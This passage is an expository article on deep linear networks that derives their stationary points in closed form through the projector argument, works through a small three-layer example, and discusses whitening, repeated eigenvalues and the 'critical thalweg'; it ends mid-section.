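# Stationary points of deep linear networks: closed-form solutions and what they imply for learning

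## What a deep linear network is and what it means to solve one

A deep linear network is a neural network without nonlinear functions. In an ordinary network, each layer multiplies its input, a list of numbers, by a matrix of adjustable weights and then applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry of the result. A deep linear network only does the multiplications, and since a product of matrices is itself a matrix, a single matrix can compute anything the network can.

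Deep linear networks are interesting because of how they train. Training a network means adjusting its weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. The usual method is gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The loss of a deep linear network is a complicated function of the weights, with many points where the slope is zero, but we can write down most of them exactly.

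This line of work begins with Baldi and Hornik's *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis* (1989). They gave two reasons why linear units were poorly regarded: the units compute only linear functions, and several layers of them collapse into one. But simulations had led people to believe that gradient descent on nonlinear networks seldom got stuck at bad solutions. Nobody had an analytical result to support this, and the linear case was the simplest place to look for one. In *Linear Learning*, a follow-up on networks with many layers, Baldi answered the complaint that "linear functions do not compute" by taking the architecture as given and studying what happens while it learns.

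The reasons for studying these networks today are much the same. Cohen and Razin (2024), in *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks*, call them trivial in what they can express but not in how they train or in which solution they reach. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, found that they go through long plateaus in training, as nonlinear networks do. Linear networks also have more practical uses. *Numerically Recovering the Critical Points of a Deep Linear Autoencoder* (2019) checks whether a numerical search finds the right points of zero slope by running it on a linear network trained to reproduce its input, where those points are known.

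### The network, its loss and its narrowest layer

A network of depth $L$ has weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_L$ and computes

$$f(x)=W_L W_{L-1}\cdots W_1\,x .$$

The matrix $W_l$ has $d_l$ rows and $d_{l-1}$ columns, so $d_0$ is the number of inputs, $d_L$ is the number of outputs, and the sizes in between are the hidden-layer widths. The depth $L$ is the number of weight matrices. Some authors count hidden layers instead, which gives $L-1$, so a "one-hidden-layer" theorem is about $L=2$. The product $W=W_L\cdots W_1$ is the end-to-end map.

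Put the training inputs side by side as the columns of a matrix $X$ and the desired outputs as the columns of $Y$. The squared loss is

$$\mathcal L(W_1,\dots,W_L)=\lVert W_L\cdots W_1X-Y\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\lVert A\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squares of all entries of $A$ (the squared Frobenius norm). Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks*, use exactly this form. Other authors put a factor ½ in front, which halves every loss value and every curvature but moves none of the points of zero slope. Formulas below carry a ½ only where they show it.

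The layer sizes limit the end-to-end map only through its rank, the number of independent directions in its output. A product of matrices cannot have a higher rank than any of its factors, so the rank of $W$ is at most the smallest of $d_0,\dots,d_L$, the bottleneck width. For example, with three inputs, three outputs and a single hidden unit, $W_2W_1$ is a column times a row, and every output lies on one line. The network can represent every matrix whose rank is at most the bottleneck width. *On the Loss Landscape of the Linear Neural Network* (Lejay, Lenotre and Toubra, 2026) gives a construction that splits the matrix into a tall factor and a wide one, pads both with zeros to fit the outer layers, and fills the layers between with an identity block. If no hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output, the network's best fit is that of ordinary least-squares regression.

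One more simplification removes the inputs from the problem. Inputs are whitened when someone has rescaled and rotated them so that $XX^\top=I$, a common preprocessing step. Expanding the square then gives

$$\lVert WX-Y\rVert^2=\lVert W-YX^\top\rVert^2+\lVert Y\rVert^2-\lVert YX^\top\rVert^2 .$$

The last two terms do not involve the weights, so training on whitened data amounts to fitting one target matrix, $T=YX^\top$, with a product of $L$ matrices. Chen, Jiang and Wang (2025), in *Error Bound Analysis for the Regularized Loss of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, start from this form plus a penalty on the weights, and note that it also covers deep matrix factorisation and low-rank adaptation, a way of adjusting large models with relatively little compute.

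The running example is the smallest network that shows most of what depth does. It has three weight matrices, all widths equal to 2, whitened inputs and the target $T=\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$, the matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

$$\mathcal L(W_1,W_2,W_3)=\lVert W_3W_2W_1-\mathrm{diag}(2,1)\rVert^2 .$$

A network with three $2\times 2$ weight matrices has twelve weights, which determine only the four entries of the product $W=W_3W_2W_1$. Suppose it is trained on two examples, the input $(1,0)$ with desired output $(2,0)$ and the input $(0,1)$ with desired output $(0,1)$. With all weights at zero, the squared-error loss is $2^2+1^2=5$. Setting $W_1=T$ and $W_2=W_3=I$, where $T=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$, brings the loss to zero.

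### How a product spoils convexity

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Convex functions are easy to minimise, because any point of zero slope is a global minimum. The squared loss is convex in $W$. It is not convex in the layers, and two weights are enough to see why. Lejay and colleagues work through the loss

$$G(v,w)=\tfrac12(1-vw)^2 ,$$

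which belongs to a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output. As a function of the product $z=vw$ it is a parabola with its bottom at $z=1$. As a function of the two weights it has slopes

$$\frac{\partial G}{\partial v}=-(1-vw)\,w,\qquad \frac{\partial G}{\partial w}=-(1-vw)\,v .$$

Both partial derivatives are zero when $vw=1$, which is a hyperbola with two branches, and when $v=w=0$. The loss is zero on the hyperbola and ½ at the origin. The origin is a saddle point, since a small step along $v=w$ lowers the loss and a small step along $v=-w$ raises it. The loss is not convex, because $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ both have loss zero but their midpoint, the origin, has loss ½.

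The running example behaves the same way. The settings $(W_1,W_2,W_3)=(T,I,I)$ and $(T,-I,-I)$ both fit the target perfectly, since the two minus signs cancel, but the loss at their midpoint, $(T,0,0)$, is again 5.

Cohen and Razin give a short proof that the layered loss is not convex when there are two or more layers and the loss on the end-to-end map does not reach its minimum at the zero map. The gradient with respect to any one layer contains the product of all the others, so every gradient is zero at the origin. A convex function with zero gradient at a point has its global minimum there, but the origin is not a global minimum of the layered loss. Baldi observed that the loss is convex in any one layer when the others are held fixed, so the non-convexity comes only from changing several layers together.

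### Kinds of stationary point

A stationary point, often called a critical point, is a setting of all the weights at which every partial derivative of the loss is zero. It is a global minimum if no other setting has a lower loss, a local minimum if no nearby setting does, and a saddle point if it is neither a local minimum nor a local maximum. A local minimum is spurious if its loss is higher than that of the global minimum. Kawaguchi proved in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* that deep linear networks with squared loss have no spurious local minima, whatever their depth and width.

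To tell these apart one looks at the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. A negative eigenvalue means that the loss curves downward in some direction. Achour and colleagues call a saddle point strict if its Hessian has a negative eigenvalue and non-strict if it has none. The origin of the two-weight loss is strict. Its Hessian is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalue $-1$ along $(1,1)$ and $+1$ along $(1,-1)$. On the hyperbola the eigenvalues are $0$ and $v^2+w^2$. The zero belongs to the direction along the curve, where the loss does not change at all. The other one varies a great deal, from 2 at $(1,1)$ to about 100 at $(10,\,0.1)$, although both points compute the same function.

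A third weight produces a non-strict saddle. Near the origin, the loss $(1-uvw)^2$ equals $1-2uvw$ plus a sixth-order term, so its Hessian at the origin is zero. The origin is still a saddle, because along $u=v=w=t$ the loss is $(1-t^3)^2$, which is below 1 for small positive $t$ and above 1 for negative $t$. The loss decreases from the origin only at third order. If exactly one weight is nonzero, as at $(0,0,c)$, the Hessian has eigenvalues $2c$, $-2c$ and $0$, so the saddle is strict.

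A stationary point whose Hessian has no negative eigenvalues is not necessarily a saddle. Wendin and Altafini (2025), in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, give the example $x^4/4$, whose second derivative is zero at its global minimum, $x = 0$. The distinction between strict and non-strict saddles matters in practice because gradient methods eventually escape strict saddles under known conditions, but no such guarantee covers non-strict ones.

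### Three tools from linear algebra

**Singular value decomposition.** Every matrix $A$ factors as $A=USV^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal (rotations, possibly with a reflection) and $S$ is zero off its diagonal. The diagonal entries $s_1\ge s_2\ge\dots\ge0$ are the singular values. The same statement as a sum is

$$A=\sum_i s_i\,u_iv_i^\top ,$$

and each term is a mode: it takes the component of the input along $v_i$, multiplies it by the strength $s_i$ and sends it out along $u_i$. The $v_i$ are eigenvectors of $A^\top A$, the $u_i$ are eigenvectors of $AA^\top$, and the eigenvalues are the $s_i^2$. For example,

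$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^\top A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The stronger mode takes the second input to the first output with strength 2, and the weaker takes the first input to the second output with strength 1. (The eigenvalues of $A$ itself are $\pm\sqrt2$, so singular values and eigenvalues are different things.)

Saxe and colleagues apply the decomposition to the target $T=USV^\top$ and change variables, replacing $W_1$ by $W_1V$ and $W_L$ by $U^\top W_L$. Rotations do not change the sum of squares, so the loss keeps its form and the target becomes the diagonal matrix $S$. The running example therefore covers every 2×2 target with singular values 2 and 1, including the matrix $A$.

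**Simultaneous diagonalisation.** A symmetric matrix has an orthonormal basis of eigenvectors. Two symmetric matrices $M$ and $P$ share such a basis exactly when they commute, $MP=PM$. The reason is short when the eigenvalues of $M$ are distinct. If $Mx=\lambda x$, then $M(Px)=P(Mx)=\lambda(Px)$, so $Px$ is an eigenvector for the same $\lambda$ (or zero) and must be a multiple of $x$. In the 2×2 case let

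$$M=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad P=\begin{pmatrix}p&q\\q&r\end{pmatrix}.$$

The upper right entry of $MP-PM$ is $4q-q=3q$, so the two matrices commute only if $q=0$, which makes $P$ diagonal too. An orthogonal projector is a symmetric matrix with $P^2=P$. It keeps the part of a vector inside some subspace and removes the rest. If $P$ is also an orthogonal projector, then $p$ and $r$ must each be 0 or 1, so only four of the infinitely many such projectors commute with $M$. Baldi and Hornik's description of the stationary points depends on this step.

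The argument fails when eigenvalues repeat. If $M$ is the identity, every $P$ commutes with it, so the argument does not restrict $P$. This is why many theorems in this field assume distinct singular values. Chen and colleagues drop this assumption, which adds a free rotation within each group of equal values.

**Best low-rank approximation.** The Eckart–Young theorem gives the matrix of rank at most $r$ closest to $A$ in the sum of squared differences. This matrix keeps the $r$ strongest modes of $A$ and drops the others, so the squared error is the sum of the squares of the dropped singular values. For $\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$ and $r=1$, the best approximation is $\mathrm{diag}(2,0)$, with error 1. We can check this on the rank-one matrices $c\,uu^\top$ with $u=(\cos\theta,\sin\theta)$. The best $c$ for a given angle is $1+\cos^2\theta$, which gives an error of $5-(1+\cos^2\theta)^2$. The error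 is 1 at $\theta=0$, 2.75 at 45 degrees and 4 at 90 degrees, where the matrix is $\mathrm{diag}(0,1)$. The lowest possible loss in the running example would therefore be 1 if the network had a hidden layer of width 1.

### What counts as a closed form

To solve a deep linear network is to list its stationary points by formula, without a numerical search. For the two-weight loss the list is the origin together with all points $(c,1/c)$ for $c\neq0$. The free number $c$ cannot go away, since multiplying $v$ by $c$ and dividing $w$ by it leaves the product alone. In larger networks an invertible matrix $C$ takes its place, because

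$$W_2W_1=(W_2C)(C^{-1}W_1),$$

and there is one such matrix for every hidden layer. Wendin and Altafini conclude that no global minimum is isolated. In the running example one may choose any invertible $W_1$ and $W_2$ and then solve for $W_3$, so the global minima fill an eight-dimensional set in the twelve-dimensional space of weights. A closed form has to mean explicit matrices up to such free factors.

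The known formulas vary in how explicit they are. For $L=2$, Baldi and Hornik gave the end-to-end map and both layers, up to $C$, at stationary points where both layers have full rank. For deeper networks, *Critical Points of Neural Networks* (2017) gives a full but recursive characterisation, in which the form of one layer yields the form of the next. Achour and colleagues write every global minimum directly, in terms of free invertible matrices and free blocks. For the remaining stationary points, their necessary and sufficient conditions do not quite coincide, and in November 2026 Lejay and colleagues still listed a closed form for all stationary weight matrices as an open problem.

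Weight decay adds a penalty on the squared size of the weights. The penalty distinguishes $(10,\,0.1)$ from $(1,1)$, even though their products are equal, so arbitrary invertible factors are no longer free and only rotations remain. For this case, Chen and colleagues give a formula that holds at every stationary point and nowhere else, provided that no hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output. Only the strength of each mode is left to compute, and it is a non-negative root of a polynomial of degree $2L-1$ in a single unknown.

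## Finding the overall maps at which the gradient vanishes

Without weight decay, the loss depends on the layers only through their product, the end-to-end map $W$. So we can first find the maps $W$ that occur at stationary points, and later find the layers that produce them. There are few such maps. The network in the running example can compute every 2×2 matrix, but only four occur at stationary points.

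### One equation for each layer

Change one layer $W_l$ by a small matrix $H$ and leave the others alone. Write $W_{b:a}$ for the product $W_bW_{b-1}\cdots W_a$, and read it as the identity when there are no layers to multiply. The end-to-end map changes by $W_{L:l+1}HW_{l-1:1}$, so to first order the loss changes by

$$2\,\langle WX-Y,\;W_{L:l+1}HW_{l-1:1}X\rangle=2\,\langle W_{L:l+1}^\top(WX-Y)X^\top W_{l-1:1}^\top,\;H\rangle ,$$

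where $\langle A,B\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. At a stationary point this must be zero for every $H$, which gives one matrix equation per layer:

$$W_{L:l+1}^\top\,(WX-Y)X^\top\,W_{l-1:1}^\top=0,\qquad l=1,\dots,L.$$

The middle factor is the same in all of them. Let $\Sigma_{XX}=XX^\top$, $\Sigma_{YX}=YX^\top$, $\Sigma_{XY}=XY^\top$ and $\Sigma_{YY}=YY^\top$. Then the middle factor is

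$$E=W\Sigma_{XX}-\Sigma_{YX},$$

which measures how strongly the errors still correlate with the inputs. Ordinary regression adjusts a single matrix, and its gradient vanishes only when $E=0$. In a deep network the gradient of each layer contains $E$ multiplied by the other layers, so it can also vanish because those layers wipe $E$ out. For the running example $E=W-T$, and the three equations are

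$$(W_3W_2)^\top E=0,\qquad W_3^\top E\,W_1^\top=0,\qquad E\,(W_2W_1)^\top=0 .$$

All three hold when every weight is zero, even though $E$ is then $-T$.

### The projector argument

Two of the $L$ equations are enough to find $W$. Multiply the equation for $l=1$ on the left by $W_1^\top$, and the equation for $l=L$ on the right by $W_L^\top$. The individual layers then combine into $W$ and disappear:

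$$W^\top(W\Sigma_{XX}-\Sigma_{YX})=0,\qquad (W\Sigma_{XX}-\Sigma_{YX})W^\top=0 .$$

(With weight decay each layer's equation has an extra term in $W_l$, and this step no longer removes the layers.)

Suppose that $\Sigma_{XX}$ is invertible. Regression then has a single solution, the least-squares map $\hat W=\Sigma_{YX}\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}$. Multiplying the left-hand equation by $\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}$ on the right gives $W^\top(W-\hat W)=0$, so every column of $W-\hat W$ is orthogonal to every column of $W$. Let $P$ be the orthogonal projector onto the column space of $W$, which is the set of outputs that $W$ can produce. $P$ leaves $W$ unchanged and sends $W-\hat W$ to zero, so

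$$W=P\hat W .$$

At a stationary point, then, the network computes the least-squares map with some output directions removed.

The other equation restricts which directions these can be. It can be written as $W\Sigma_{XX}W^\top=\Sigma_{YX}W^\top$. The left side is symmetric, so the right side is too. Substituting $W^\top=\hat W^\top P=\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}\Sigma_{XY}P$ turns the right side into $\Sigma P$, where

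$$\Sigma=\Sigma_{YX}\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}\Sigma_{XY}.$$

A symmetric matrix equals its transpose, and the transpose of $\Sigma P$ is $P\Sigma$. So $P$ and $\Sigma$ commute.

Now let $u_1,u_2,\dots$ be the orthonormal eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, with eigenvalues $\lambda_1>\lambda_2>\cdots$, and suppose that no two eigenvalues are equal. Since $P$ commutes with $\Sigma$, it is diagonal in the basis of the $u_i$, with only zeros and ones on its diagonal. Let $S$ be the set of positions that hold a one, and $U_S$ the matrix whose columns are the eigenvectors in $S$. Then $P=U_SU_S^\top$ and

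$$W=U_SU_S^\top\,\Sigma_{YX}\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}.$$

The loss follows by expanding the square:

$$\lVert WX-Y\rVert^2=\operatorname{tr}(W\Sigma_{XX}W^\top)-2\operatorname{tr}(W\Sigma_{XY})+\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_{YY}.$$

For $W=P\hat W$ the first two traces are $\operatorname{tr}(P\Sigma)$ and $-2\operatorname{tr}(P\Sigma)$, which leaves

$$\mathcal L=\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_{YY}-\operatorname{tr}(P\Sigma)=\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_{YY}-\sum_{i\in S}\lambda_i .$$

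Achour and colleagues state both formulas in this form for networks of any depth and credit the formula for the map to Baldi and Hornik.

Let $\hat Y=\hat WX$ be the regression's fitted outputs on the training data. Then $\Sigma=\hat Y\hat Y^\top$, and $\lambda_i$ is the sum of squares of the fitted outputs along the direction $u_i$. Keeping mode $i$ lowers the loss by $\lambda_i$. If $S$ contains every mode, the loss is $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_{YY}-\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$, which is the regression's own error and the lowest loss any linear network can reach.

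Eftekhari (2020), in *Training Linear Neural Networks*, reaches the same description through principal component analysis, which finds the few directions that hold most of a data set's sum of squares. Eftekhari splits $Y$ into $\hat Y$ and a remainder that the weights cannot affect, so training amounts to finding the best approximation of $\hat Y$ with rank at most the bottleneck width. Eftekhari matches the stationary points of the two problems only for maps whose rank equals the bottleneck width. Lejay and colleagues extend the match to every lower rank, showing that a map occurs at a stationary point of the network exactly when it is a stationary point of the loss restricted to matrices of the same rank.

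### Which subsets occur

The derivation shows that every stationary map belongs to some subset $S$. Achour and colleagues prove the converse, that every subset no larger than the bottleneck width occurs. Their example uses the layers

$$W_L=\begin{pmatrix}U_S&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_1=\begin{pmatrix}U_S^\top\hat W\\0\end{pmatrix},$$

with an identity block, padded with zeros, in each layer between. We can check the gradients directly. Here $E=-(I-P)\Sigma_{YX}$, and $U_S^\top(I-P)=0$, so the equations for all layers except the last hold. The last equation reduces to $(I-P)\Sigma U_S=0$, which holds because $\Sigma$ only rescales the eigenvectors in $S$.

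In the running example $\Sigma=TT^\top=\mathrm{diag}(4,1)$ and $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_{YY}=5$. There are four subsets:

| Modes kept | $W$ | $E=W-T$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | $0$ | $\mathrm{diag}(-2,-1)$ | 5 |
| second only | $\mathrm{diag}(0,1)$ | $\mathrm{diag}(-2,0)$ | 4 |
| first only | $\mathrm{diag}(2,0)$ | $\mathrm{diag}(0,-1)$ | 1 |
| both | $\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$ | $0$ | 0 |

Only the last row corresponds to a minimum, and the rest to saddle points. A hidden layer of width 1 would rule out the last row.

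A point can compute one of these maps without being stationary. The weights $(W_1,W_2,W_3)=(0,I,I)$ also compute the zero map and have loss 5, but the gradient with respect to $W_1$ is $-2T$, so gradient descent moves away from them at once.

The number of maps on the list grows quickly. With ten outputs there are $2^{10}=1024$ maps if there is no bottleneck, and $1+10+45+120=176$ with a bottleneck of width 3. Different maps can have the same loss. For example, a target with singular values 5, 4 and 3 on whitened inputs has $\lambda=25,16,9$. Dropping the mode of strength 5 adds 25 to the loss, and so does dropping the other two, although the first map has rank 2 and the second has rank 1. Chitour, Liao and Couillet (2018), in *A Geometric Approach of Gradient Descent Algorithms in Linear Neural Networks*, add the assumption that different subsets of the $\lambda$ values have different sums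 when they prove that almost every starting point of a one-hidden-layer network leads to a global minimum. Wendin and Altafini relate each loss on the list to the singular values of the data that the network has learnt, but the loss identifies the learnt modes only when this assumption holds.

### Inputs that are not whitened

When the inputs are not whitened, the importance of a mode depends on the inputs as well as on the coefficients in $\hat W$. Keep the least-squares map $\hat W=\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$, but let the second input be three times as large as the first, so that $\Sigma_{XX}=\mathrm{diag}(1,9)$. Two examples are enough for this: the input $(1,0)$ with output $(2,0)$, and the input $(0,3)$ with output $(0,3)$. Then

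$$\Sigma=\hat W\Sigma_{XX}\hat W^\top=\mathrm{diag}(2^2\cdot1,\;1^2\cdot9)=\mathrm{diag}(4,9),$$

and $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_{YY}=13$. The losses are 13 for the zero map, 9 for $\mathrm{diag}(2,0)$, 4 for $\mathrm{diag}(0,1)$ and 0 for $\hat W$. The mode with the smaller coefficient is now the more important one. A network with a hidden layer of width 1 should keep the coefficient 1 and give up the coefficient 2. If we had applied the Eckart–Young theorem to $\hat W$ itself, we would have kept the wrong mode, with a loss of 9 instead of 4. The theorem has to be applied to the fitted outputs $\hat WX$.

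Chitour and colleagues avoid this difficulty by beginning with the inputs absorbed into the first layer, which in the notation used here means replacing $W_1$ by $W_1\Sigma_{XX}^{1/2}$. The new problem has whitened inputs and the target $\hat W\Sigma_{XX}^{1/2}$, which is $\mathrm{diag}(2,3)$ in this example. The squares of the target's singular values are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$. The replacement is invertible, so it takes stationary points to stationary points with the same loss. But it stretches $W_1$, so it changes the path that gradient descent takes between them.

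Correlated inputs also turn the modes. Suppose both inputs have size 1 and correlation ½:

$$\Sigma_{XX}=\begin{pmatrix}1&\tfrac12\\[2pt]\tfrac12&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma=\hat W\Sigma_{XX}\hat W^\top=\begin{pmatrix}4&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ are about 4.30 and 0.70, and the leading eigenvector points about 17 degrees away from the first output axis. If the regression fits the data perfectly, the best map of rank one is roughly

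$$W\approx\begin{pmatrix}1.83&0.28\\0.55&0.08\end{pmatrix},$$

with a loss of 0.70. The map $\mathrm{diag}(2,0)$ has a loss of 1 and no longer occurs at any stationary point, because the projector $\mathrm{diag}(1,0)$ does not commute with this $\Sigma$. So for general data one cannot read the stationary maps off the least-squares map alone.

### The valley floor

The equation $W^\top E=0$ allows any projector, and $EW^\top=0$ then restricts the choice to projectors that commute with $\Sigma$. Lejay and colleagues base their account of the loss on this difference. They call the set of maps that satisfy the first equation the critical thalweg, after the geologists' word for the line that joins the lowest points of a valley floor.

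The paper defines the critical thalweg without using gradients. A map $W$ is in it if no square matrix $M$ makes $WM$ a better fit than $W$, meaning that mixing the inputs first cannot help. Because the loss of $WM$ is convex in $M$, this holds exactly when the gradient with respect to $M$ is zero at $M=I$, which is the equation $W^\top E=0$. So whenever the gradient with respect to $W_1$ vanishes, the end-to-end map is in the thalweg, whatever the gradients of the other layers are. In particular, the thalweg contains every stationary map.

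We can also build the thalweg one subspace at a time. For each subspace of the output space, the loss is convex on the set of maps whose outputs lie in that subspace, and it has a single lowest point there, $P\hat W$, where $P$ is the projector onto the subspace. The thalweg is the set of these lowest points over all subspaces.

For the running example, take the line in the output space at angle $\varphi$ to the first axis, spanned by $u=(\cos\varphi,\sin\varphi)$. The lowest point for this line is

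$$P_\varphi T=u\,(2\cos\varphi,\ \sin\varphi),\qquad \mathcal L=5-(4\cos^2\varphi+\sin^2\varphi)=4-3\cos^2\varphi .$$

As $\varphi$ goes from 0 to 90 degrees, the loss rises from 1 to 4. At 45 degrees it is 2.5, slightly less than the 2.75 for the best symmetric matrix for that line. These maps form a closed loop, and together with the zero map and $T$ they make up the whole critical thalweg. If we factor $P_\varphi T$ into three layers as Achour and colleagues do, the gradients with respect to $W_1$ and $W_2$ are zero for every $\varphi$. The gradient with respect to $W_3$ has size $3\lvert\sin2\varphi\rvert$, which is also the steepness of the loss along the loop. It is zero only at 0 and 90 degrees, which give the two rank-one maps in the table.

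Lejay and colleagues prove this in general. On the thalweg the loss is $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_{YY}-\operatorname{tr}(P\Sigma)$, and among projectors of a given rank, $\operatorname{tr}(P\Sigma)$ is stationary at $P$ exactly when $P$ commutes with $\Sigma$.

They also draw the whole loss in a plane. Let $\rho=\lVert WX\rVert/\lVert Y\rVert$ be the relative size of the predictions, and let $\theta$ be the angle between the predictions and the desired outputs, each treated as one long vector. Then

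$$\mathcal L=\lVert Y\rVert^2\,(1-2\rho\cos\theta+\rho^2).$$

Every map in the thalweg lies on the curve $\rho=\cos\theta$, where the loss is $\lVert Y\rVert^2(1-\rho^2)$. There, $\rho^2$ is the uncentred coefficient of determination, the share of the sum of squares of $Y$ that the predictions account for. The four maps of the running example have $\rho^2=0$, $0.2$, $0.8$ and $1$, at angles of 90, 63.4, 26.6 and 0 degrees.

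Lejay and colleagues claim that gradient descent soon reaches the valley floor, called the critical thalweg, and then follows it downhill. They tested this on networks with one hidden layer of width 200, running 2,000 steps from 50 random starts. The runs ended in the thalweg with the loss still falling slowly, and none stopped at a saddle point. The test was narrow because the target outputs were the inputs plus a little noise. Lejay and colleagues have not yet proved how fast gradient descent approaches the thalweg.

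### What the theorems assume about the data

The list of subsets depends on $\Sigma_{XX}$ being invertible and $\Sigma$ having no repeated eigenvalues. Kawaguchi, and later Achour and colleagues, also assume that there are at least as many examples as inputs and at least as many inputs as outputs, and that $\Sigma_{XY}$ has full rank. They assume nothing about the hidden widths. Full rank makes the column space of $W$ equal to that of $W_L\cdots W_2$, the part of the network after the first layer. Their proof projects onto this second space, and they need the two spaces to be equal to describe the individual layers.

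If $\Sigma_{XY}$ does not have full rank, $\Sigma$ has a zero eigenvalue. For the target $\mathrm{diag}(2,0)$, the subsets $\{1\}$ and $\{1,2\}$ give the same map and the same loss, since the target is zero along the second direction. The layers after the first may still produce outputs in that direction, so their product can have rank 2 while $W$ has rank 1.

These assumptions are mild for measured data. Achour and colleagues repeat Baldi and Hornik's remark that rank-deficient matrices form a set of measure zero, and Chitour and colleagues note that the targets with distinct singular values form an open and dense set. But the assumptions can fail for designed data sets. For example, classification data sets often encode the correct class as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. If all classes have the same number $n$ of examples and a linear map fits the labels perfectly, then $\Sigma=YY^\top=nI$,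 so all the eigenvalues are equal.

Lejay and colleagues assume only that $\Sigma_{XX}$ is invertible, which means that $X$ has full column rank, since they write the examples as rows of $X$. *Critical Points of Neural Networks* drops this condition too. Both therefore have to deal with repeated eigenvalues.

### Repeated eigenvalues

Take the least-squares map $\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$ again, this time with $\Sigma_{XX}=\mathrm{diag}(1,4)$. Then $\Sigma=\mathrm{diag}(4,4)$, and every projector commutes with it. The loss on the loop of rank-one maps is $8-4=4$ at every angle, and all of these maps are stationary. At 45 degrees, for instance, the map is

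$$P\hat W=\begin{pmatrix}1&\tfrac12\\[2pt]1&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}.$$

The map $\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1/2\\ 1 & 1/2\end{pmatrix}$ predicts $(1,1)$ for both inputs, $(1,0)$ and $(0,2)$, whose desired outputs are $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$. Its squared errors add up to 4, as they do for $\mathrm{diag}(2,0)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(0,1)$. Those two maps, previously isolated, now belong to a continuum of stationary maps.

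The subset $S$ loses its meaning here, because any pair of perpendicular directions will do as eigenvectors of $\Sigma$. What survives is a count. *Critical Points of Neural Networks* records, for an eigenvalue that occurs $m_i$ times, the number $p_i\le m_i$ of directions that the network has captured. These directions may be any $p_i$ orthonormal vectors in the eigenspace. Lejay and colleagues call the list of counts a signature. In both versions the loss is

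$$\mathcal L=\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_{YY}-\sum_i p_i\lambda_i ,$$

where the sum runs over the distinct eigenvalues. Here the count can be 0, 1 or 2, so the possible losses are 8, 4 and 0.

The loss changes gradually as two eigenvalues approach each other. On a loop that turns from $u_1$ to $u_2$, its slope is $(\lambda_1-\lambda_2)\sin2\varphi$. When the eigenvalues are nearly equal, the theorem still gives two separate stationary maps, but the valley floor between them is almost flat. A numerical search that stops when the gradient is small could stop anywhere along it.

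### Inputs that do not span the input space

$\Sigma_{XX}$ is singular when some nontrivial linear combination of the input features is zero in every example. This always happens when there are fewer examples than features. Then the inverse in the formula for $W$ does not exist, and the regression has many solutions.

The projector argument still works if we apply it to the predictions $WX$ instead of to $W$. *Critical Points of Neural Networks* replaces the inverse by the pseudoinverse $X^\dagger$, which undoes $X$ as far as possible and is zero on the rest. The product $X^\dagger X$ is the projector onto the row space of $X$, and

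$$\Sigma=YX^\dagger XY^\top .$$

At a stationary point, $WX=P\,YX^\dagger X$, where $P$ now projects onto the column space of $WX$ and again commutes with $\Sigma$. The formula for the loss stays the same, but $W$ is no longer unique, because adding to it a matrix $N$ with $NX=0$ does not change any prediction on the training data.

Not every such $N$ gives another stationary point, as we can see by deleting one of the two examples from the running example. Only the input $(1,0)$ with desired output $(2,0)$ remains, so $\Sigma=\mathrm{diag}(4,0)$ and the possible losses are 4 and 0. The maps with loss 0 are

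$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&a\\0&b\end{pmatrix}$$

with $a$ and $b$ arbitrary, and all of them are stationary, since $E=0$. At loss 4 the first column of $W$ must be zero, and $E=\mathrm{diag}(-2,0)$. The equation $(W_3W_2)^\top E=0$ then forces the first row of $W_3W_2$ to be zero, and with it the first row of $W$. Only the maps $\mathrm{diag}(0,b)$ are left. *Critical Points of Neural Networks* handles this with a free matrix for each layer and a side condition that the free matrices must satisfy.

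Chitour and colleagues point out that discarding the redundant part of the data leaves a smaller problem in which the full-rank assumption holds. The smaller problem gives the right losses and predictions on the training inputs, but it leaves out $a$ and $b$, which are the network's output for the input $(0,1)$.

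## Recovering the individual layers from the overall map

A stationary map determines only the product of the layers. If the fit is perfect, any layers with that product form a stationary point, because every gradient has the error matrix $E$ as a factor and $E$ is zero. At the other stationary maps $E$ is not zero, so whether the layers form a stationary point also depends on how the map is factorised, as it did for the zero map.

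### Where the freedom comes from

One source of freedom is the choice of basis in each hidden layer. Changing these bases replaces each $W_l$ by $D_lW_lD_{l-1}^{-1}$, where the $D_l$ are invertible and $D_0=D_L=I$, and leaves the product unchanged. If the gradient for layer $l$ was $G_l$, it becomes $D_l^{-\top}G_lD_{l-1}^\top$. A zero gradient therefore stays zero, so a change of basis takes stationary points to stationary points.

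The other source is hidden directions that do not affect the network's output. Suppose the running example had three units in each hidden layer instead of two. $W_1$ could then send any combination of the inputs to the third unit, and $W_2$ could multiply it by any number, as long as $W_3$ gave the result zero weight.

Wendin and Altafini show that two settings of the weights have the same product if they differ by a change of basis and by added terms that vanish on multiplication. They call finding a condition that is both necessary and sufficient "a hard problem". The problem is easier at stationary points, where the weights must also satisfy the gradient equations.

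### The parameterisation

Achour and colleagues combine both kinds of freedom in one formula. Let $S$ be the set of modes that the map keeps, $r$ their number and $Q$ the set of modes it drops. Let $U_S$ and $U_Q$ hold the matching eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, and let $\hat W$ be the least-squares map. Then

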